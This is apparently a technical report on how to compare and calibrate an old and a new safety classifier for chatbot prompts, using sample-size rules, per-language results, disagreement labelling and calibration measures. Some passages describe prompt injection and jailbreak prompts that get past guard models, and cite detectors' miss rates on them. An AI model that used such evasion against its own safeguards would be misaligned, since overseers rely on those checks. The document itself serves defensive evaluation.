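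Every number in a column corresponds to the same number of flagged prompts. To measure a rate to within 25%, the operator needs about 64 flagged prompts, whether finding them takes 6,400 prompts or 64,000. With 1,000 stored prompts and a rate of 1%, as in Shire and Kim's first phase, the margin is 63%, so a single measurement could easily come out at 0.4% or 1.6%.

Correia and colleagues derive almost the same formula for how far the alert rate will end up from its target when Feedzai chooses a threshold from n unlabelled scores. The share of the population above that threshold varies from sample to sample, with a variance of about a(1 − a)/n for a target alert rate a. An operator that sets a threshold on one sample and checks it on another of the same size has sampling error from both, so its total margin of error is about 1.4 times as large as with one.

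Distinguishing world A from world B takes more than 10,000 benign prompts. With that many, the margin of error on a false-positive rate of 1.15% is about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 210 false alarms in the running example. The two worlds differ by 250 false alarms, so their intervals would overlap.

The comparison needs fewer harmful prompts than harmless ones, because a true-positive rate of 80% is easier to measure than a false-positive rate of 1%. Measuring a rate p to within a margin d, both written as fractions, takes n = 4p(1 − p)/d² prompts. For a rate of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 256 harmful prompts. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding that many in a random sample would mean labelling about 25,600 prompts, which is a strong reason to keep a stored set.

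A classifier can make no errors on a small benign set and still have a high enough false-positive rate to make most of its flags wrong in deployment. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on 115 to 118 harmless English messages in each of several harm categories. The service flagged none of them in three categories, but the data could not rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. If 1% of messages were harmful, that rate would make four out of five flags wrong.

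### What totals hide

The running example's prompts consist of 80,000 in English and 20,000 in other languages:

| | Prompts | Incumbent flags | Candidate flags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80,000 | 1,400 | 1,900 | +36% |
| Other languages | 20,000 | 390 | 190 | −51% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,790 | 2,090 | +17% |

An operator who saw only the total would think the candidate was somewhat stricter and might raise the threshold to reduce flags, which could only lower the 190 flags in other languages further. The lost flags may have been false alarms, in which case users who write in those languages are better off, or they may have been the only protection those users had. Finding out which requires labeled prompts in those languages.

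The sample-size rule applies separately to each slice (a subset such as one language or one category of harm). The 20,000 prompts are enough to show that flags fell by half. But if only 500 of them were in one language, the old classifier would flag about ten of those, and a drop to five could easily be chance.

Comparing many slices creates another problem, because one will look worst even if their true error rates are the same. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages with 100 test cases each and a true error rate of 10% in every language. The best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 cases each, the gap was 4.6 points. They recommend about 200 cases per language to detect one whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others', and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.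 An operator that also wants results for each category of harm needs that many cases for every combination of language and category.

### Differences between languages

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five openly available systems on hate speech in eleven languages. Two were versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and their results on the same statements show how a change of model can affect languages differently. The table shows how often each version missed implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or swearing) and how often it flagged harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it.

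| Language | Hate missed, 0.6B | Hate missed, 8B | Harmless flagged, 0.6B | Harmless flagged, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.0% | 8.6% | 41.3% | 26.2% |
| German | 33.1% | 15.9% | 49.9% | 31.0% |
| Polish | 42.1% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% |
| Arabic | 49.7% | 63.4% | 43.4% | 28.7% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 72.1% | 77.1% | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Average of all eleven | 33.0% | 23.9% | 42.7% | 27.0% |

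The larger model is clearly better on average, and it misses fewer statements in nine of the eleven languages. But in Arabic it misses about 20 more of the roughly 145 statements than the smaller model does. In Hindi it misses only about seven more, which may be chance. Looking only at false alarms would suggest that Arabic speakers had gained as much as everyone else.

These figures don't predict error rates on ordinary traffic, because the harmless statements were deliberately difficult. The guard models were also built to judge chatbot requests rather than hate speech, and the researchers have ties to a company that sells moderation systems. But both models were tested on the same statements, so these problems affect the comparison less than they affect the individual rates.

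The study's toxicity classifier shows more directly how the same threshold can produce different error rates in different languages. Its typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of harmless statements in French and 58% in Portuguese, and missed 54% of hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese.

A single calibration figure for all languages can miss such differences. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, which is not a safety task. A score that was accurate in one language was too high or too low in another, and the opposite errors partly cancelled in the average. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found a similar problem in general text classification.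 With one threshold for all languages, a classifier was confident enough to label 17% of Tigrinya tweets by itself, but it was right about 38% of the time, little better than guessing among three labels.

Guards differ in how sensitive they are to language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), the decisions of two large models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, did not shift in any group of languages. Across five small guards, the average true-positive rate fell by only about one point in each group, but one guard lost 5.5 points on languages with little training data, and two others began to block more in Swahili and Amharic. So an operator can't infer from one model's behaviour how its replacement will treat the same languages.

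### Differences between harms and attacks

A set of harmful prompts measures detection only for the kinds of harm it contains. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a chatbot in the text it reads. At fixed thresholds, the detectors missed between 1% and 14% of standalone jailbreak prompts, which resemble the examples they were built to catch, but 69% to 97% of instructions placed in a document to change the chatbot's task. An operator who tested only jailbreak prompts would have thought all three detectors were good.

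Rare harms also have little effect on an overall calibration error. One of Biswas's tests contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector had a calibration error of 0.062 on the whole set but 0.907 on the attacks alone, because it gave most attacks a score near zero. Attacks made up only 7% of the inputs, so even a near-maximum error on them added less than 0.07 to the total.

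In Shire and Kim's study, the label-free checks missed a shift confined to one category of harm, but held-out labelled harmful prompts revealed it. To reveal such shifts, a stored set needs enough prompts in every category that the operator's policy covers. A total over all categories would dilute the change, as the English prompts did in the running example.

### Benchmarks and live traffic

Public benchmarks are easy to obtain, but their mix of prompts differs greatly from a chatbot's traffic. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) collects about 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, and 47% of the samples are malicious. On such a mix, the incumbent in the running example would flag 38% of inputs, compared with 1.8% on its real traffic, and 98.6% of its flags would be right, compared with 44.7%.

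The operator can correct for the share of harmful prompts by measuring the two error rates separately. It can't correct for benign prompts of the wrong kind. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one public dataset and then measured the false-positive rate on others:

| Benign inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
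| Prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts from a jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Prompts with words typical of attacks | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The choice of benign prompts determines which detector looks best. ProtectAI-v2 has the fewest false alarms on the jailbreak dataset but by far the most on emails and tables. Biswas set the thresholds with only 399 prompts, so each threshold depended on about four of them, but the small sample can't explain this reversal. More prompts from the same dataset wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise false-alarm rate for that dataset.

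Calibration results depend on the dataset too. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had a lower average calibration error than Llama Guard 3 across seven sets of prompts, 14.4% against 16.1%. But on OpenAI's moderation dataset, WildGuard's error was 33.8% and Llama Guard 3's was 13.9%. An operator should therefore draw most of its benign prompts from its own traffic. It can keep harder prompts, such as harmless questions with alarming wording, separate so that they don't distort the overall false-positive rate.

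A company's own stored data can also be a poor guide. For a new client with no history, Feedzai adjusted scores using their distribution in its training data. Correia and colleagues found that about 18 times as many of the client's live transactions scored above 0.9 as intended. After Feedzai refitted the adjustment to the client's own traffic, the error in the 0.7 to 0.8 band fell from 207% to 7.1%.

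### When a reference set goes stale

A reference set can stop matching the traffic over time. Berlin argues that in security detection malicious inputs change quickly while benign ones stay comparatively stable, so the harmful set will usually need replacing sooner. Benign traffic also changes when a company adds a language or a new product. Sabadin and colleagues recommend refreshing test sets on a schedule, because the words people use to express harm change. If the operator replaces every prompt at once, it can't tell whether a change in results comes from the new model or the new prompts, unless both models score the old and new prompts.

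The sets also need to stay out of the training data. A candidate is usually trained later than the incumbent, so it has had more chances to learn from a public benchmark or the operator's own reviewed cases. If it was trained on those prompts, it will perform better on them than on new ones, an advantage the incumbent won't have.

Stored replies may no longer be representative after the operator changes its chatbot, even if users keep asking the same questions. Liu and colleagues compared guard models on replies from different chatbots. The original Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. These exact figures are uncertain because the number of replies per chatbot was probably small, given that two other guards achieved a perfect F1 score on one chatbot's replies. An operator replacing both its chatbot and its classifier should still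 have reviewers label replies from the new chatbot before comparing the two classifiers.

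## Which decisions change, and are the changes right?

Two classifiers with identical score distributions can flag different prompts. For example, one might flag a request for bomb-making instructions while the other flags a chemistry homework question. Scoring the same prompts with both classifiers shows which decisions change, but checking whether the changes are right requires labels.

### Labelling the disagreements

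Labels are most useful on prompts where the two models disagree. If both models flag a harmful prompt, both have caught it, and if neither flags it, both have missed it. Such prompts count equally for both models, so

change in harmful prompts caught = harmful prompts that only the candidate flags − harmful prompts that only the incumbent flags

In the running example, the candidate flags 690 prompts that the incumbent doesn't, and the incumbent flags 390 that the candidate doesn't. Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 200 prompts from each group, and the operator estimates the number of harmful prompts in each group by multiplying the harmful share of the sample by the size of the group. The table shows the typical result in world A, where the candidate catches more harm than the incumbent, and in world B, where it catches less.

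| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful among 200 that only the candidate flags | 49 | 14 |
| Harmful among 200 that only the incumbent flags | 10 | 77 |
| Estimated change in harmful prompts caught | about +150 | about −100 |
| 95% margin of error | ±43 | ±36 |

With p and q as the harmful shares in the two groups, the margin is

1.96 × √(690² × p(1 − p)/200 + 390² × q(1 − q)/200)

Neither interval comes near zero, so the 400 labels show the direction of the change in each world, which the 100,000 unlabelled scores could not. The labels can also be used to estimate the change in false alarms. Because the candidate flags 300 more prompts in total, it raises about 150 more false alarms in world A and 400 more in world B.

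If reviewers instead labelled 400 random prompts from all traffic, the two classifiers would disagree on only about four of them. Reviewers would need to label about 40,000 random prompts to match the margin in world A.

Balachandran (2026) proves in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that if two models disagree on a share ρ of inputs, labelling only those inputs reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 1/ρ. In the running example, that factor is 93. The result holds for any measure of error that depends only on the decision and the correct label. In tests on 785 model updates, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. The language models in those tests had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

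Balachandran's method needs no labels when the models' disagreement rate is below the accuracy loss the operator will tolerate, because accuracy can't fall by more than that rate. It cleared 56% of harmless updates this way. This shortcut can be dangerous for a safety classifier. An operator willing to lose two percentage points of accuracy would approve the candidate in world B without labels, since the models disagree on only 1.08% of prompts. Accuracy would fall by only half a point, but the candidate would miss 100 more of the 1,000 harmful prompts. To be sure without labels that the true-positive rate falls by no more than one point, the operator would need a candidate that drops at most 10 of the incumbent's flags.

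### What the disagreements leave out

Labelling disagreements does not help find harmful prompts that both models miss. The 97,520 prompts that neither model flags include 30 harmful ones in world A and 150 in world B. A random sample of 1,000 of these prompts would typically contain no more than one or two harmful ones. Even if reviewers found none in the sample, there could still be as many as 290 among the 97,520.

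The operator therefore knows that the candidate catches about 150 more harmful prompts in world A, but not how much the true-positive rate rises. The rate rises by 15 percentage points if the traffic contains 1,000 harmful prompts and by 7.5 if it contains 2,000.

An operator that already knows the incumbent's true-positive rate can work out the candidate's. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, did this at Medtronic for a model that screens recordings from implanted heart monitors. With P as the estimated number of positive cases,

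new true-positive rate = (old true-positive rate × P + change in positives caught) / P

In world A this gives (800 + 150) / 1,000, or 95%.

The Medtronic team labelled only the 307 of 4,302 recordings on which the two models disagreed. To estimate the new model's performance, it assumed that the old model correctly cleared 72.7% of the recordings that did not show the heart condition, as in an earlier study. This gave an estimate of 87.5% for the new model, close to the 88.9% measured on a second, fully labelled set of 1,372 recordings. The match is weaker evidence for the estimate than it appears, because the old model cleared 81.4% on the second set. Assuming that rate for the first set would have raised the new model's estimate to 96%. However, the second set came from different patients, so the old model may have done worse on the first.

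With some measures, labelling only the prompts where two models disagree isn't always enough to rank them. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten inputs, four of them positive. One model flags six inputs, and the other flags three of those six. One of the three disputed inputs is positive. If both models flag the other three positives, the model that flags fewer inputs has the higher F1, 0.86 against 0.80. If neither model flags them, its F1 is lower, 0 against 0.20. Across 3,200 pairs of classifiers, labelling every disagreement was enough in about 79% of cases to guarantee choosing a model with an F1 within 0.01 of the better one's.

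Measures that use the scores themselves depend even more on cases where the classifiers agree. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), labelling every disagreement settled which model was most accurate in all 108 test conditions, but it never settled which was best on a measure that also accounts for the models' confidence. Labelling only the disagreements is therefore enough to compare harm caught and false alarms at fixed thresholds, but not to compare calibration.

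### When the labels are wrong

Prompts that divide two classifiers are often hard for people too, so reviewers will mislabel some of them. Suppose they mislabel a share e of the harmful prompts and the same share of the benign ones. The operator then measures

(1 − 2e) × true change + e × 300

where 300 is the difference in total flags. With 10% of labels wrong, the loss of 100 harmful prompts in world B looks like a loss of 50. With 20% wrong, it disappears, because 0.6 × (−100) + 0.2 × 300 = 0. Random mistakes favour the model that flags more, since reviewers have more of its flags to confirm by mistake.

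Having several reviewers label each prompt might reduce this error, but labelling more prompts wouldn't. If each reviewer has a 20% error rate and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three has an error rate of about 10%. The mistakes won't be independent if the policy is unclear.

Reviewers who know which model flagged a prompt can distort the comparison further. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) warns that people may defer to an updated model because they assume it must be better than the old one. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 16% of the benign prompts that only the candidate flags, and made no other mistakes, the measured loss in world B would again disappear.

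Reusing old review decisions can cause a similar bias in the incumbent's favour. Reviewers may have judged the incumbent's flags knowing that it had raised them, while nobody has judged the flags that only the candidate raises. It's safer to have the same reviewers label both groups from scratch, in random order, without seeing the scores or the models' decisions.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a comparable procedure for a system that filters requests to AI agents. A stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the filter's decision. Independent adjudication then covers the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The developers don't count a disagreement as an error until it has been adjudicated. Sampling agreements is also useful when comparing two classifiers, because it can reveal mistakes that both make.

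### Compatibility, churn and regressions

Much of the research on changed decisions concerns people or software that rely on a model's output. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed measuring how many of the old model's correct decisions survive an update:

compatibility score = inputs that both models get right / inputs that the old model gets right

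In one study, researchers trained a model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) added a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. They trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, changing only the random seed. The compatibility score was 94.5%, meaning that the second model got about one in twenty of the first model's correct decisions wrong. The first model had also made 78.3% of the second model's errors. An operator can therefore expect any retraining to change some decisions.

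*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip, which other researchers call a regression, and measures negative flips as a share of all inputs. Churn counts every changed decision, right or wrong, so measuring it requires no labels. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a new model to imitate the old one's outputs is equivalent to training it under an explicit limit on churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) estimates the churn to expect from an update from how much equally good models disagree.

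For the running example, these measures give:

| Measure | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| Negative flips | 0.54% | 0.79% |
| Compatibility score, all prompts | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Compatibility score, harmful prompts only | 97.5% | 81.3% |

Only the last row clearly shows the damage in world B. The overall compatibility score barely changes because almost all of the old classifier's correct decisions are on benign prompts that neither model flags. A safety team should calculate the score separately for harmful and benign prompts.

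Recent commercial models show regressions too. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as regressed if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions regressed and 11.3% improved. All nine of their comparisons contained both gains and losses.

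Judging whether a search result is relevant is a task closer to moderation. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly, while switching back to Llama 3 misjudged 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 had judged correctly.

An operator needs labels to identify regressions, but signals available without labels could help them decide which prompts to label first. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several such signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's. Some were informative, but none worked best for every task or every update.

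Counting changed decisions without labels is still useful when a developer meant to change only one kind of decision. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) have the developer declare before training which inputs the update should affect, and then count the changed decisions on all other inputs. They tested this mainly on language models answering multiple-choice questions. When they trained the models on one subject or one new policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were on the declared inputs. After medical and legal updates, 7% to 13% of the decisions on other inputs switched between right and wrong, while accuracy on those inputs changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

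A safety team that retrains a classifier on new rules about weapons could check in the same way whether its decisions about self-harm have changed. It should first run the old classifier twice on the same prompts. Usama and Qadir found that the same model can change some of its decisions when inputs are batched differently, and such changes are most likely close to the threshold.

### Should an update preserve the old decisions?

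One objection to these measures is that preserving the incumbent's decisions also preserves its errors. In world A, half of the 1,080 changed decisions are corrections. The candidate catches 170 harmful prompts that the incumbent missed and removes 370 of its false alarms. An operator who only minimised churn would lose these corrections. Bansal and colleagues likewise point out that a new model trained to imitate the old one learns its mistakes. They prefer a training method that penalises the new model more heavily for errors on inputs the old one got right.

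The compatibility score avoids this problem because it counts only decisions the old classifier got right. This requires knowing which decisions were right, and Hatherley points out that this is not always possible. For example, doctors have no agreed test for sepsis. Similarly, careful reviewers disagree about how content policies apply to some cases.

The main argument for compatibility is that people adapt to the model they have. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI adviser recommended whether to reject an object as defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, so they had to learn when to trust it. Halfway through 150 rounds, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players did worse than with no update if the update introduced errors on new kinds of object, but better if it introduced no new errors.

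Other software can also depend on the old model's behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues simulated a fraud filter that looks for misspelt company names on receipts. An update raised the text-recognition model's accuracy from 64% to 77% but made the model more likely to confuse similar characters. The estimated chance of misreading the fake name "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%.

For safety classifiers, this argument is strongest when people review the flags. Reviewers who have learned that the incumbent often flags crime fiction can dismiss those cases quickly, and a new kind of false alarm would slow them down. But they can learn the candidate's usual false alarms too, while the candidate will keep missing the same harmful prompts for as long as it is in use. The argument is weaker when a flag automatically triggers a refusal. Attackers may also have learned what the incumbent misses, which is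 a reason not to preserve its errors. Srivastava and colleagues accept that giving up some compatibility for accuracy can be the right choice.

Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, suggest keeping both models and combining their predictions. In a safety filter, the simplest way to combine them would be to flag every prompt that either model flags. In the running example, that would catch 970 harmful prompts in world A and 850 in world B, more than either model catches alone. But the operator would have to run both models and handle 2,480 flags instead of 1,790.

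## How is the new model's calibration measured?

Measuring calibration requires labeled examples from the whole range of scores, not just examples where the two classifiers disagree. An operator needs calibrated scores if it treats them as probabilities, for example to set a threshold based on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, or to estimate how much of its traffic is harmful.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

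To draw a reliability diagram, the operator sorts labelled prompts into bins by score and plots one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful prompts on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the prompts:

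ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

Here n_b is the number of prompts in bin b, N is the total, s_b is the bin's mean score and h_b is the share of its prompts that are harmful.

In the running example, suppose the incumbent's flagged prompts have a mean score of 0.90 and the rest a mean of 0.002. Two bins then give:

| Incumbent's score | Prompts | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
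| Below 0.80 | 98,210 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.80 or higher | 1,790 | 0.90 | 0.447 | 0.453 |

The ECE is 0.0179 × 0.453, or 0.008. Fewer than half of the prompts the model flags are harmful, but an operator who saw only the ECE would think the model almost perfectly calibrated.

Studies of guard models usually take the guard's verdict at a threshold of 0.5, call the probability of that verdict its confidence, and compare confidence with accuracy. Harm scores of 0.02 and 0.98 then fall into the same bin, and opposite errors can cancel. For example, if half the verdicts at 90% confidence are "unsafe" and right 80% of the time, and the other half are "safe" and always right, the bin's accuracy is 90% and its measured error is zero. A published figure of this kind therefore isn't directly comparable with one an operator has computed from harm scores.

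### The Brier score and its parts

A model that gives every prompt a score of 0.01 has an ECE of zero when 1% of prompts are harmful. It is also useless, because it can't tell any prompt from any other. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, takes both calibration and discrimination into account. If all the prompts in a bin have the same score, it splits exactly into three parts:

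Brier score = Σ (n_b / N)(s_b − h_b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(h_b − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, which is how far each bin's share of harmful prompts is from the prevalence π. A larger value is better. The last term depends only on the traffic.

The next table applies this to the running example, treating each model's flagged and unflagged prompts as two bins. The candidate's scores also average 0.90 on flagged prompts, and they average 0.012 on unflagged ones. As before, the candidate catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in world A and 700 in world B.

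| | Constant 0.01 | Incumbent | Candidate, world A | Candidate, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0037 | 0.0043 | 0.0068 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0035 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0144 |

The candidate's scores are too high in both bins, so its ECE equals its mean score minus the prevalence and is the same in both worlds. The Brier score differs between the two worlds, but it is slightly better for the useless constant model than for the incumbent, which catches 80% of harm. Only the discrimination part of the Brier score shows that the incumbent can separate harmful from harmless content. Lek and colleagues report Brier scores for 13 guards without splitting them into calibration and discrimination, so a guard's low score could come from either or both.

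### Bins, small samples and pooled errors

Equal-width bins work poorly on live traffic. If 95% of prompts score below 0.10, the lowest of ten bins holds 95% of them and dominates the average. The usual fix is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of prompts, but ten of them are too coarse. In the running example, the top bin would hold 10,000 prompts and mix the candidate's 2,090 flags with 7,910 prompts it doesn't flag. An operator needs narrower bins at the top, such as the highest-scoring 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.

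In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks and found that equal-width and equal-mass bins gave ECEs within 0.003 of each other. But half of the items were harmful, a very different share from that in live traffic, so the two methods may not agree as closely there.

The ECE also comes out too high when there are few labels. It adds up distances regardless of direction, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel. For a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ECE measured with ten bins would average about 0.07 on 200 labelled prompts and about 0.007 on 20,000.

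An operator can correct for this by squaring each gap and subtracting the part that chance would produce:

corrected squared gap = (s_b − h_b)² − h_b(1 − h_b) / (n_b − 1)

If a bin of 20 prompts has a mean score of 0.50 and 12 of them are harmful, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.013. Subtracting the correction gives a slightly negative result, so the bin gives no evidence of miscalibration. One can also simulate labels many times as if the scores were true probabilities, compute the ECE each time, and check whether the real ECE is clearly higher than the simulated values.

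Ranking models by ECE takes more labels than ranking them by accuracy. When Hu cut the sample to 50 items per benchmark, the order of five models by F1 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.99 with the full-sample ranking), but the correlation for ECE fell to 0.87.

Pooling all prompts can hide very poor scores on attacks, as it did for one of the prompt-injection detectors Biswas tested. Hu found the opposite split in Llama-3.1-8B, which had an error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones because it flagged nearly everything.

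Errors calculated separately for harmful and benign prompts don't measure calibration alone. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 prompts a score of 0.80, 20 of them are benign, and the model is wrong about each of those with 80% confidence. Splitting by label therefore mostly shows which way a model errs. To test calibration within groups, an operator should group prompts by something it knows before labelling them, such as the language, the topic or whether the prompt contains a pasted document.

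A team can also measure calibration error only near the decision threshold. It compares the mean score of prompts in a band around the threshold, say from 0.70 to 0.90, with the share of them that are harmful. With 400 labels in the band, the margin of error on that share is at most five percentage points. In the running example, the candidate's ECE in world A is about two and a half times the incumbent's, but almost all of the extra error comes from prompts that the candidate doesn't flag. Among flagged prompts, the gap between the mean score and the harmful share is about 0.45 for both models.

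### Sampling by score

A random sample of 900 prompts would contain only about 19 that the candidate flags. The operator can instead choose how many prompts to label in each part of the score range, and then weight each label by the number of prompts it stands for. Here it labels 300 in each of three groups, in world A:

| Candidate's score | Prompts | Mean score | Harmful among 300 | Weight per label | Estimated harmful |
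|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 95,000 | 0.003 | 0 | 317 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.80 | 2,910 | 0.32 | 4 | 9.7 | 39 |
| 0.80 or higher | 2,090 | 0.90 | 136 | 7.0 | 947 |

The weighted total is 986 harmful prompts, or 0.99% of traffic, close to the true 1%. The ECE needs the same weights:

ECE = 0.950 × 0.003 + 0.029 × 0.307 + 0.021 × 0.447 = 0.021

Without them, the operator would conclude that 15.6% of prompts are harmful and that the ECE is 0.25, about twelve times too high.

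Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. Finding one harmful prompt in the sample from the lowest group would have added 317 to the estimated total, and finding none among 300 is consistent with as many as 950 in the whole group. An operator that cares about missed harmful prompts should use more of its labels on this group.

The same calculation can include labels from prompts on which the classifiers disagree. If reviewers labelled 200 of the 690 prompts that only the candidate flags, each labelled prompt represents 3.45 prompts. Fraud labels arrive late or not at all, so Correia and colleagues at Feedzai corrected only for undersampling, which doesn't require labels. They acknowledge that this leaves every other distortion in place.

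### Comparing two models' calibration

Both models should score the same labelled prompts, and the operator should use both models' scores to sample prompts for labelling. If it uses only the new model's scores, it will label too few of the prompts that only the old model scores highly.

A paired bootstrap then gives an interval for the difference in ECE between the two models. The operator randomly draws prompts with replacement from each sampling group, matching the group's original size and keeping each prompt's label, weight and two scores together. The operator then computes both models' ECE on the new sample and records the difference. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it excludes zero, the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models need the same number of bins because using more bins biases ECE further upward.

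Separate intervals for each model can leave it unclear which is better calibrated. Hu reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.168 for Gemma-2-9B, with an interval from 0.148 to 0.188, and 0.195 for Qwen2.5-7B, with an interval from 0.175 to 0.216. The intervals overlap, but both models judged the same items, and items that mislead one model often mislead another. An interval for the paired difference could well be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. Anyone can calculate it, because Hu released every item's scores.

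Reliability diagrams need intervals too. In a bin of 20 prompts, 10 of them harmful, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 30% to 70%, so a point can lie well off the diagonal by chance. Drawing both models' curves on one diagram, with an interval for each point, shows at which confidence scores the models differ.

### The 2024 study of guard models

Liu and colleagues published the main study of guard calibration in October 2024. They tested nine guards on twelve public datasets and computed the ECE of each guard's verdicts using 15 equal-width bins. The guards date from 2023 and 2024, and several now have successors.

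Six of the nine classifiers could judge prompts. Their expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over seven sets of prompts, ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. All nine could judge replies, and their ECE on these ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor.

Overconfidence explains only part of the calibration error. On a dataset of HarmBench requests that contains only harmful prompts, Llama Guard 2 missed 11.3% of them and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 30.3%. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence accounts for at most 11.3 points of that error. The other 19 or more points must come from correct verdicts that the guard gave with too little confidence.

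Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts, which attackers disguise to get past safety measures. The six guards had an average ECE of 51% on these prompts, compared with 21% on the seven ordinary sets and 20% on the replies to the jailbreak prompts. (The paper gives 54% for the jailbreak prompts, which seems to leave out WildGuard.) WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard can give mostly correct verdicts under attack and still be poorly calibrated.

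The ECE on replies also varied with the chatbot. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% on replies from Qwen to 37.3% on replies from Koala. But each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 replies. On 45 replies, even a calibrated guard would have an ECE of more than 10% by chance if its confidence were spread evenly over the bins. The effect of chance is smaller when most confidences are near 100%, as they often were here, but it could still explain the smaller differences between chatbots.

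The researchers tried three corrections. Temperature scaling used a temperature fitted on the 450 prompts of XSTest. Contextual calibration divides the guard's probabilities for each input by its probabilities for a blank input. Batch calibration divides them by the average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled inputs instead. The table shows the average ECE for some of the guards, in percent.

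| Guard and task | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

No correction reduced calibration error on every dataset, and some increased it substantially. Batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's error on the all-harmful HarmBench set from 8.8% to 23.3% because it treats a high average score as a bias to remove. Temperature scaling worked better when the temperature was fitted on prompts similar to the test set. On WildGuard's test prompts, a temperature fitted on XSTest reduced Llama Guard's error from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 similar prompts reduced it to 19.9%.

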